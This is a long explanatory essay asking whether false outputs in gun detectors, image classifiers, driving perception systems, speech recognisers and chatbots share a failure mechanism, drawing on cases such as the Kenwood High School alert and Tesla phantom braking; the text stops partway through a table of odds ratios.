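# Do false outputs in perception and in text generation share a failure mechanism?

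## Four kinds of false output, and what it would mean for them to share a mechanism

Machine-learning systems that recognise images, steer cars, transcribe speech or write text all sometimes produce false outputs, meaning outputs that are wrong about the input or about the world. Engineers and journalists often call all of these "hallucinations". Four cases illustrate the range of errors the word describes.

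On 20 October 2025 a gun-detection system raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland, where a student had been eating crisps while he waited for a lift home. Omnilert's software searches ordinary security-camera footage for objects that look like firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) recounts a lawsuit in which four students allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent, and that police arrived with weapons drawn. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the student's hand movements and the position and shine of the object all contributed to the alert, and that the crisp packet alone did not set it off.

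Two months later the owner of a new Tesla told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the car had braked hard on a residential street at night with nothing visible ahead. The account in NHTSA's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025) rests on one driver's word and does not include what the car's software had registered. But NHTSA (2026) counted 1,182 complaints of unexpected braking in a single investigation covering 695,000 Teslas.

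Speech recognisers have a similar problem. OpenAI's Whisper has written whole sentences for stretches of recording in which nobody spoke. The best-known case involves a chatbot. *What are AI hallucinations?* (China, 2023), an explainer on IBM's website, describes how a US lawyer asked ChatGPT for case law in 2023 and got back a list of cases with docket numbers and quotations, though several of the cases did not exist.

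All four failures may have the same cause, with each system filling in what it expected in place of what was there. A fix for one might then help with the rest. But if the causes differ, using the same word for all four is misleading.

A misclassification is a wrong label chosen from a fixed list. A false detection is a report of an object where there is none. An insertion is a word in a transcript with no counterpart in the speech, and an invented transcript is the extreme form, in which the system produces fluent text that is not in the audio. A confabulation is a fluent, plausible and false statement from a language model. These categories can overlap. The crisp packet case was both a misclassification and a false detection, because the software gave a real object the wrong label and reported a gun where there was none.

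### The word "hallucination"

In computer vision, "hallucination" at first named something that engineers wanted. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) set out to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance footage. Many different sharp pictures shrink to the same blur, so a tiny face doesn't contain enough information to determine the sharp picture. Baker and Kanade therefore gave their program a collection of sharp photographs of faces. For each pixel of the large picture, the program finds the photograph whose coarse features at that spot best match the input, and copies its gradients (how brightness changes from one pixel to the next), which carry the fine detail. It then computes the picture that comes closest to both reproducing the input when shrunk and matching the copied gradients.

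Baker and Kanade's program took three slightly shifted copies of a face, each 12 pixels wide and 16 high, and produced a single image of 96 by 128. They wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated", and meant this as a description of success. The program restored eyebrows and lips for which the input held little evidence. But on random images it did only about as well as a standard enlargement formula with no built-in assumptions about the subject, and on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than the formula.

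Later, "hallucination" came to mean a fault. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces this use through machine translation, image captioning and object detection. By 2017, machine translation researchers were using the word for fluent output unrelated to the source sentence. In image captioning and object detection, it meant reporting things that were not in the picture. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the word spread well beyond computer science. Maleki and colleagues found no consistent definition among the 333 they collected.

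Language researchers had a reason to borrow the word "hallucination". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) starts from the psychological definition of a hallucination as a percept in a waking person without an appropriate external stimulus. Generated text, it points out, can likewise seem to rest on a real source when it does not. The survey defines hallucination in text as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided, and divides it into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives examples of both. A summary that dates the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019 makes an intrinsic error, because it contradicts the source. A summary that adds a vaccine trial the source never mentions makes an extrinsic error, which can't be checked against the source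 and may even be true.

The psychological definition, read literally, fits some of the four opening cases much better than others. A recogniser that transcribes silence reports a stimulus that is absent, and perhaps so does a car that brakes for nothing. In the crisp packet case, the system misidentified a real stimulus, which a psychiatrist would call an illusion. The lawyer's chatbot had no stimulus to misidentify, because nobody had given it any court records.

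Psychiatrists whom Maleki and colleagues cite object to the word "hallucination" because AI has no sensory perception to go wrong and because the metaphor adds to the stigma of schizophrenia. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a philosophical argument that a language model is indifferent to truth, which is a different failing from misperceiving it. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), adds that the metaphor shifts blame from the developer to the machine. These critics mostly have chatbots in mind. The objection about perception has less force for a car's camera, which does take in information from its surroundings.

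Popular usage ignores all this. China's explainer illustrates the harm of hallucinations with a medical model that marks a benign skin lesion as malignant. That is a misclassification, which doctors have long called a "false positive". Further down the same page, China lists "mislabeling an image" as an ordinary mistake rather than a hallucination, which seems inconsistent. Šekrst favours the wide usage on principle, and thinks the discussion should extend beyond language models because other systems "may exhibit similar phenomena", but it still needs to be shown that the phenomena are similar in a way that matters.

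Researchers also use the word "hallucination" loosely. A 2024 audit of 103 language-processing papers found that most of them didn't define it. The auditors also surveyed 171 practitioners and, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, found a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how the people affected experience it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many of the others counted hedged answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe..." together with flat falsehoods, or at least didn't separate the two.

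One proposed replacement for "hallucination" is "confabulation", which in medicine means a false account that a patient gives to fill a gap in memory, without intending to deceive. The term fits the invented court cases rather well, because it describes filling a gap with something plausible and doesn't imply perception. Marwala suggests "model confabulation", and the US standards institute NIST uses "confabulation" in its guidance on generative AI. Maleki and colleagues reply that this word is also associated with mental illness, and they lean towards "fabrication".

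Kim and colleagues would reserve "confabulation" for one subtype. They ask a model the same question in many wordings. If some wording brings out the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion; if none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. This narrow sense is useful within a language model but has no obvious counterpart in a car, so the broad sense, any fluent and plausible falsehood from a language model, is easier to use when comparing systems.

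### Prior, evidence and the decision to act

The case for a common cause starts from a piece of probability theory that Baker and Kanade built into their program explicitly. The prior is what a model expects before it sees the input, learned from its training data. The evidence is what the present input shows. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(gun | shape) = P(shape | gun) × P(gun) / P(shape)

In an invented example, one in 10,000 of the objects that pass a school camera is a gun, and a certain gun-like shape appears with 99 percent of guns and 1 percent of other objects. Out of a million objects, 100 are guns, and 99 of those show the shape. So do 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless objects. An object with the shape is therefore a gun in 99 cases out of 10,098, or about 1 percent. In a place where one object in ten is a gun, an object with the same shape would be a gun about 92 percent of the time,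 solely because the prior probability of a gun is higher.

If the shape turns up equally often with and without a gun, the answer is just the prior. The suspected common cause can now be stated more exactly. The input is weak, the prior is strong, and the system outputs the prior as if it had come from the input. Baker and Kanade's eyebrows fit that description, and perhaps so do a transcript of silence and an invented court case with a plausible name. Baker and Kanade's program kept the prior in a separate term, but training a neural network mixes the prior into the same weights that process the evidence. This makes it hard to tell whether a given error came from giving the prior too much weight or from processing the evidence incorrectly.

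The prior can also be wrong for the input. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data the model learned from, such as an outdoor scene given to a program trained only on faces. The face enlarger did worse on outdoor scenes than a formula with no learned expectations, so its learned prior made its results worse there.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the predictions it makes at 90 percent confidence are correct. A single false alarm at 90 percent, if the students' figure is right, doesn't show whether Omnilert is calibrated, since one in ten such alerts should be false. Testing its calibration would require a long run of alerts sorted by confidence, which the public figures don't provide. Matthews reports that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools over two years required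 the police, but some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. Calibration also differs from accuracy. A forecaster who gives the average yearly chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

A probability does not yet tell a system what to do. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only when the danger is absent, so on average it costs (1 − p) × C_FA. Holding back costs p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

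p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. If missing a gun is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it drops to 0.01, and 99 in every 100 alarms that barely clear the threshold will be false, even if the system is perfectly calibrated and nothing has malfunctioned. Omnilert has maintained that its software operated as designed at Kenwood. Under this rule, software can operate as designed and still raise a false alarm.

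Omnilert faces lawsuits over both kinds of mistake. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges that the software failed to detect the attacker's handgun. With the same software and cameras, a lower threshold would make missed guns, as alleged in Nashville, rarer and false alarms, as in Maryland, more common.

The penalties for errors also depend on the situation. NHTSA closed its Tesla investigation partly because it saw little demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). One of the motorists in Topalidou (2026), *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'*, describes a car that suddenly stopped while travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway, where a false alarm could plainly do much more harm. For a chatbot whose developers reward right answers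 and do not penalize wrong ones, the false-alarm penalty C_FA is zero and any guess is worth making. This incentive also comes up in discussion of a recent proof linking false statements to classification errors.

A system abstains when it reports no object, leaves the transcript empty or writes "I don't know". A chatbot that declines to answer is merely unhelpful, but abstaining can be dangerous for a car, because a car that reports no object drives on as though the road were clear. If it is wrong, its abstention is a miss. Kim and colleagues observe that language models say "I don't know" increasingly often, and argue that researchers should count these replies separately from errors. Marwala's claim that language models have no inherent mechanism for saying it is therefore too strong, at least by now.

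### Three strengths of the claim

"They share a mechanism" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from the weakest to the strongest.

The weakest sense of sharing a mechanism is that the same statistical description fits all the failures. This may well be true, but it tells us little about whether they arise in the same way. Bayes' rule and the threshold rule apply to anything that has to guess under uncertainty, including doctors and smoke alarms, which work very differently inside.

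A stronger claim is that the same internal process causes the errors. To support it, a researcher has to find internal activity that accompanies false outputs in one model, find a counterpart in another, and then change that activity to see whether the errors come and go with it. The last step is necessary because activity can track an error without causing it. It is also unclear what "same" means for systems with few parts in common. Many speech recognisers have an encoder, which turns the sound into internal numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into words one at a time. A plausible hypothesis about an invented transcript is that the decoder keeps writing when the encoder gives it nothing useful. To apply this hypothesis to a braking system that writes no text, a researcher would have to identify which part corresponds to the decoder.

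The most practical claim is that the same intervention removes the errors. It is the easiest to test, by applying the fix and counting the remaining errors, but we learn little about their causes from a fix that works. A higher threshold, for example, reduces false alarms whatever produced them. It may also just replace false alarms with misses, so a fair test has to count both.

Even within language models, one fix may not work for every kind of error. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods and found that attempts to correct answers worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which they define narrowly. This is partly because they define a semantic illusion as an error that some rewording corrects. But confabulations also remained the hardest to correct when the model was given outside knowledge, which the definitions do not guarantee.

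### Three questions to ask of each case

False outputs differ first in whether the input determines the correct answer. A sharp photograph of a dog shows which animal is in it, and a silent recording has a blank transcript. Errors on such inputs mean that the system failed to use evidence it had. A blurred face does not determine what the eyebrows look like. The lawyer's request did not determine which cases existed, so ChatGPT had to draw on its training or an outside source.

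The systems also differ in whether their list of possible outputs is closed or open. A classifier with a thousand labels can give 999 wrong answers for a given input, but it can't invent a label, because people wrote the list. A detector has fixed labels but can attach them to any part of the scene. A recogniser or a language model can produce nearly any string of words, including the name of a court case that never took place. An open list also makes confidence harder to define. The threshold rule requires one probability for one claim, but a paragraph contains many claims, and the model's probability for a particular wording is not its probability that the content is true.

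Finally, the systems differ in whether they can abstain. The simplest image classifiers must choose one of their labels for every input, even a picture of television static, so their output for that picture is certain to be false whatever they compute. ChatGPT could have abstained when the lawyer asked for precedents, by answering "I don't know of any." Its failure to do so must come from its training or from what it computed at the time.

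## Image classifiers that name the wrong thing

The arithmetic in the last step of the simplest image classifiers forces them to assign a label to every picture. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results and passes them on. Many networks also replace negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU). The last layer produces one score for each label, and a score can be any number, positive or negative.

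A formula called softmax then turns the k scores z_1, ..., z_k into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_k))

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a classifier has only the labels cat, dog and horse, and someone gives it a photograph of a teapot. The scores are −9 for cat, −5 for dog and −8 for horse. Softmax turns these into 1.7 percent for cat, 93.6 percent for dog and 4.7 percent for horse, so the classifier labels the teapot a dog with high confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities don't show that all three labels fit badly. Adding 10 to every score, which gives 1, 5 and 2, would produce the same probabilities.

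Another design treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, using the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). With the original scores, the probability of a dog would be 0.7 percent. Engineers can't simply swap the formulas in a finished network, because softmax training doesn't give the overall level of the scores a meaning. They have to train the network on yes-or-no questions from the start, as the builders of many object detectors do.

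The sum-to-one rule forces the classifier to pick a label but not to be confident, since the three probabilities could have been a third each. The confidence comes from the gap between the scores, and if every training picture shows a cat, a dog or a horse, nothing in training discourages a large gap on a picture of a teapot.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the classifier gives "none of these" a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. The forced choice is therefore an unusual case of a prior overriding evidence, because the prior comes from the people who wrote the list of labels rather than from training data. They can remove it by adding a "none of these" label.

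### Overlapping classes and bad labels

Some apparent errors come from the labels. For over a decade, researchers have trained and compared classifiers on ImageNet-1k, which contains more than a million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. The classes include both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and a picture alone can't show which of the two is correct.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a relabelling of the test pictures for 625 of the classes, in which annotators marked every listed object they could find. About 40 percent of the pictures needed more than one label, and about 5 percent showed nothing on the list. These figures may not hold for the other 375 classes. The annotators were also shown the 20 most likely labels according to existing models, which helped them remember the classes but may have biased their answers towards the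 models' predictions.

If a photograph shows a monitor on a desk and its official label is "desk", a classifier that answers "monitor" loses a point for a true statement. On the 5 percent of images with no correct label, every answer is false, and a classifier gains a point only by repeating the annotator's mistake. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) also reports that bad labels can change which model ranks highest, and that the errors have spread to other test sets built from ImageNet.

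A prior does play a part in the sunglasses case. When one object has two names, the classifier can only choose between them by how often each appeared in training. But the prior there breaks a tie rather than overriding contrary evidence. A wrong training label is a different problem because it teaches the network a false link between evidence and answer.

### Backgrounds that stand in for objects

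A classifier can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one underlying problem, shortcut learning. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures laid out the same way. When the shapes swapped corners, it classified the stars as moons and the moons as stars. It had learned position instead of shape. Both rules fitted the training data perfectly, so nothing in that data favoured the intended one.

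Photographs contain coincidences of the same sort, because zebras usually stand in grassland and sharks usually swim in water. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) identifies such pairings as a dominant source of misleading correlations in models like CLIP, an OpenAI system that labels a picture by comparing it with short captions. The paper's benchmark tests 18 versions of CLIP by varying the objects and surroundings separately. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of the problem, because a wrong answer might come from the background or from confusion between two similar species.

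A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) presents a method that drops patches to find out which ones the prediction depends on. For some ImageNet classes, several different models relied heavily on patches outside the object, most likely because of the data they share.

Newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have the problem too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns and tested 15 of these models, and even the best often followed the pattern instead of the object. Extra training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not met before, but it lowered their overall performance. That drop makes sense if shortcuts usually give the right answer. Developers have released much stronger models since mid-2025, so the benchmark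 is better evidence that the problem continued after the older classifiers than of how common it is now.

Of the learned causes, this is the closest match to a prior overriding evidence. An expectation from training (zebras go with grassland) outweighs the animal's visible shape. However, the grass is also in the picture, so one could equally say that the network used real evidence and gave it the wrong weight. The case also differs from a speech recogniser transcribing silence, because a clear photograph of a cow on a beach contains everything needed for the right answer, while silence contains no speech to transcribe.

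### Small crafted changes

In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters a picture, usually too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how a slight change in each of the 150,528 input numbers would affect the score for a wrong label, then adjust every number in the direction that raises that score. Each adjustment has very little effect on its own, but together they can change the label.

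Many researchers took this for a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the network is picking up real patterns that happen to be fragile. They defined a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

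E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of, for example, a dog until a trained network labelled it a cat, then gave it the label "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so nearly every picture looked mislabelled to a person. Then they trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the new network got 63 percent right when they had chosen the false labels at random. In a harder version, they always used the next class on the list as the false label, so the visible shapes consistently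 pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 44 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The alterations must therefore have carried information that is true of real cats.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers trained networks on pictures without the non-robust features. These networks were harder to attack but less accurate on natural images. The theory explains why an attack built for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same fragile patterns from similar data.

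Fragile patterns in the data probably don't explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates alterations that use these patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. Fragile patterns are also sometimes visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people guessed the machine's label more often than chance would predict for most of the altered pictures.

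Current models remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Models that used the original CLIP to process pictures failed badly, and two hardened versions of CLIP gave only limited protection. Including attacked pictures in large-scale training on images and text together helped most. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compared two openly available models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, and found that higher ordinary accuracy did not always come with greater resistance to attack.

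The attacker in these cases changes the evidence and the network responds to the change, so the error doesn't come from a prior overriding the evidence. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the training data even justify the network's response.

### High confidence far from the training data

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images without starting from photographs of objects. They used evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly mutate images and keep the ones the classifier labels most confidently, and a more direct search that follows the network's gradients. The results included an image that looked like television static, which a leading classifier of the time labelled a lion with 99.99 percent confidence. Because the searches selected for high confidence, these images don't show how the classifier would treat random static.

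*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a more general argument. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input, z = Vx + a. As an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger number t, it eventually stays inside a single region, where the scores are t · Vx + a. The gaps between the scores then grow linearly with t, and softmax pushes one probability towards 100 percent unless the leading scores tie.

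In the cat, dog and horse classifier, the stated confidence rises quickly as the input becomes less like anything in the training data. If Vx is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and we ignore the constant a, the probability of a dog is 41 percent at t = 1 and 93.6 percent at t = 10. At t = 100 it differs from 100 percent by less than one part in a trillion.

Pixel values in real images have a maximum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence in practice, though many inputs still produce very high confidence. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training for low confidence on such inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score grows larger than all the others far from the training data,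 which also lets the classifier abstain.

The 99.99 percent confidence in "lion" comes from applying learned rules to images far from the ones they were fitted to. This is nearly the opposite of a prior overriding evidence. ImageNet has about the same number of training pictures in each of its 1,000 classes, so a classifier that ignored a meaningless input and fell back on its prior would give each label about 0.1 percent. It would still have to name something, but any sensible confidence threshold would reject the answer.

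Newer classifiers seem to behave better on less extreme inputs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and current classifiers on altered photographs and on natural changes in the data. The older ones were overconfident on familiar pictures and became extremely so as conditions worsened. The current ones tended to be underconfident on familiar pictures, and their confidence came closer to their accuracy under changed conditions. That is an improvement for a camera in bad weather, but it doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues, whose result concerns inputs much further from the training data than a degraded photograph.

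### The Kenwood High School alert

The gun detector at Kenwood High School was one step in a process that also involved several people. Its alert carried the 90 percent figure, according to the Lawyers' Committee (2026), the civil rights group representing the four students. The alert went first to Omnilert's staff, who looked at the image. A company spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so the staff verified and forwarded it within seconds. He blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it. The student, Taki Allen, said police showed him the image and it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert has declined to release it.

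According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. The lawsuit alleges a slightly earlier arrival, with six police cars surrounding the students by 7:21, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026).

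The classification error was corrected within two minutes, but the cancelled alert kept circulating, which created the danger. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the video. The state's inspector general for education concluded, as The Banner reported, that zooming in could make a user miss the cancellation message. According to the lawsuit, the principal passed on a screenshot, which would not have updated when the alert was cancelled. By the time officers set out, they were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which included neither the classifier's probability nor the verdict of the three people whose job was to check the alert.

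Human review was supposed to catch most mistakes, and usually did. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software first flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the forwarded alerts needed the police. Together, these figures suggest that of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than 4 called for a police response. With so many harmless alerts, the reliability of the people who handle them and the messages they pass on matters at least as much as the reliability of the classifier.

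The original error is hard to attribute to any one of the causes above. Nobody crafted the image to fool the software, and a school gun detector's training data should have included scenes similar to a teenager outside a school. A shortcut is plausible. The student's hand helped to trigger the alert, and the inspector general described it as holding an item that "extended slightly beyond the fingers" near the hip. If the training pictures of guns mostly showed hands in that pose, the software could have learned to detect the pose instead of the gun. But Omnilert's reviewers made the same mistake, which suggests that the image was ambiguous or that they deferred to the software. The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a web page about the case, warns that people tend to trust automated alerts even when the evidence contradicts them.

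The inspector general also said the software showed no bias because it looks at objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather was not persuaded and suspects that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning is weak, because a network can learn a shortcut involving skin colour from pixels without being given racial categories. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students would be a better test.

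Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, and the inspector general recommended that the district reconsider that number. Schools in Charles County, also in Maryland, use the same software but send alerts only to the security team. The safety director there told The Banner that the schools had had no false positives, though he also described following up on alerts about students with toy weapons. He may have meant that no false alarm had got past his team.

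## Driving systems that brake for objects that are not there

At Kenwood High School, several people had a chance to review the gun detector's false alert before the police arrived. When a car brakes for something that isn't there, the mistake passes through several stages of software instead, often in about a second, and the driver may not know until the car slows down.

### From a laser pulse to the brakes

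Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on an empty motorway. Its lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes, detects an echo after 0.22 microseconds. Light travels 66 metres in that time, out and back, so the sensor records a point 33 metres ahead.

Each lidar sweep produces a cloud of such points, and a neural network called the detector searches the cloud for objects. For each object, it outputs a box, a label such as "vehicle" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold.

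This filter is limited because scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1. Melotti, Bastos and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing the False Positive Rate Using Bayesian Inference in Autonomous Driving Perception*, found this pattern in a trained network's scores after softmax. If a false object scores 0.98, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 won't remove it. Melotti and colleagues lowered the false positive rate by replacing softmax with functions fitted to the raw scores, which preserved more of the difference between strong and weak evidence.

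Next, a tracker matches the boxes in each sweep with those in the sweep before, usually by how near they are and how much they overlap. It estimates each object's speed from the change in position. A braking controller then works out how long the car has before it hits the object:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

For a stationary phantom 33 metres ahead, this gives 33 / 30 = 1.1 seconds. In the simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025), the controller brakes hard when this value drops below 1.2 seconds, so the phantom would trigger an emergency stop. The controller has no access to the laser points that produced the box, so it cannot distinguish a phantom from a real car.

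### Reflections and other misread signals

The echo in this example could be genuine. A shiny surface can reflect a laser pulse sideways onto a parked car, and the echo returns by the same route. Lidar software assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line. If the surface is 10 metres away and the parked car is 15 metres from the surface, the software correctly measures a distance of 25 metres but places the car directly behind the surface.

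*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) studied such reflections as a security problem. In its simulations, a car running the open-source driving software Autoware stopped for the phantom on every drive without a defence, and when another car was following, that car hit it from behind. The phantom can stop the car without a false label, because driving software often keeps a grid of the surrounding space and marks any cell with laser points in it as occupied, even if the detector labels those points only as "unknown".

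*MirrorGuard* removes phantom objects using physics, with no learned part. An opaque surface blocks the direct view of anything behind it, so a point that seems to lie beyond the surface must be a reflection. The reflection's echo is also dimmer because it bounces off the surface twice. On real recordings, a filter based on these facts removed 96 percent of the phantom's points and kept 99.99 percent of the other points.

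Cameras have a similar problem when a pedestrian's reflection shows in the car's own paintwork. Radar has a different problem because many car radars measure distance and speed well but height poorly. A steel plate over roadworks or an overpass beyond a rise can therefore return a strong echo that resembles a stopped vehicle in the lane. Engineers can make the software discount echoes from stationary objects, but this would also discount the echo from a broken-down lorry.

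None of these errors requires a learned expectation. Engineers built in the straight-line assumption, which one could call a prior, and it is correct for nearly every pulse. A language model answering from memory has no true signal, like the pulse, to misread. The nearest equivalent in text is probably a chatbot that accurately summarises a document containing a mistake.

### Detectors that report what is usually there

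A detector can also report an object because that kind of object usually appears in that place. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert tested this in *Hallucination in Object Detection* (2021) with DelftBikes, a set of 10,000 bicycle photographs, many with parts missing. Annotators marked 22 parts in each picture, drawing a box where any missing part should have been. Kayhan and colleagues trained three well-known detectors on 8,000 of the pictures, using only the parts that were present, and then counted how often the detectors reported parts that were not there in the other 2,000.

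A reported part counted as in position if the area shared by its box and the expected box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. The detector Faster R-CNN reported 14 percent of the missing parts in roughly their expected places, and the other two, RetinaNet and YOLOv3, reported about 20 percent. When position didn't matter, Faster R-CNN reported 32 percent and the other two almost 80 percent.

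RetinaNet's reports therefore carried very little information about whether a part was there. Ignoring position, it reported 99 percent of the parts that were present and 79 percent of those that were missing. About two thirds of the parts in the collection are present, so Bayes' rule gives

0.665 × 0.99 / (0.665 × 0.99 + 0.335 × 0.79) ≈ 0.71

A detection by RetinaNet raises the probability that the part is there from about 67 percent to 71 percent, while one by Faster R-CNN raises it to about 85 percent. Yet the two detectors scored about the same on the usual measure of accuracy, which gives little weight to false detections made with low confidence.

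The bicycles stand in similar poses, and the average positions of the 22 parts form a recognisable bicycle, so a detector could easily learn where each part belongs. This case fits the idea of a prior overriding the evidence much better than a reflection does, because a clear photograph of a bicycle without a front wheel shows that the wheel is missing.

However, Kayhan and colleagues counted hidden parts as missing, even those only partly covered. Hidden parts make up about 40 percent of the "missing" group, and a detector that reports a saddle under a plastic bag is arguably right. The researchers left the role of context to future work, so they didn't test whether detectors still report the false wheel when the rest of the bicycle is removed. The detectors are also old. Roads have regularities too, such as cars in lanes, but the study doesn't show that any car has braked because of them.

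### How long an object must last

Engineers can filter out brief false detections without knowing their cause by making the car wait to brake until an object has appeared in several frames in a row. If false detections occurred independently in 1 percent of frames, all three frames in a given run would contain one about one time in a million. But real errors aren't independent. A reflection lasts as long as the car, the surface and the reflected object stay lined up, so it may well outlast any wait short enough to be safe.

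Ganiuly and colleagues measured the effect of waiting before braking. They first ran six driving scenarios 120 times each without added errors, and the controller braked hard in 6.1 percent of runs, always for a real hazard. They then altered the detector's output to imitate lidar interference. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of highway runs, and in 72.6 percent of those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

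The 41.8 percent figure measures how a simple controller responds once a phantom exists, not how often phantoms occur on real roads. In 38.7 percent of the affected runs, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds just after the false braking, which makes a rear-end crash more likely.

Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7 percent. In another part of the study, a real car ahead vanished from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of the highway runs ended in a collision. A three-frame rule should make this worse, since the car would have to appear in three consecutive frames again, but Ganiuly and colleagues don't report results for that combination alone. Another safeguard, which slowed the self-driving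 car whenever detections became unstable, reduced collisions to 9.4 percent of runs and made journeys 6.8 percent longer.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at a single simulated junction, where a car without right of way had to find a gap between five approaching vehicles. They compared 8,695 ordinary runs with 9,661 runs in which they tampered with the car's list of objects. They expressed the effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an accident with and without the error. The odds are the chance of an accident divided by the chance of no accident.

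Errors in recognising objects raised the odds most, with a ratio of 4.09, against 2.40 for errors in position and 1.81 for delays. It would be easy to read the 4.09 as the danger of phantoms, especially as Nascimento and colleagues call every error they inject a "hallucination". But most of the effect comes from objects that the car failed to register:

| Recognition error | Odds ratio for an accident |
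|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
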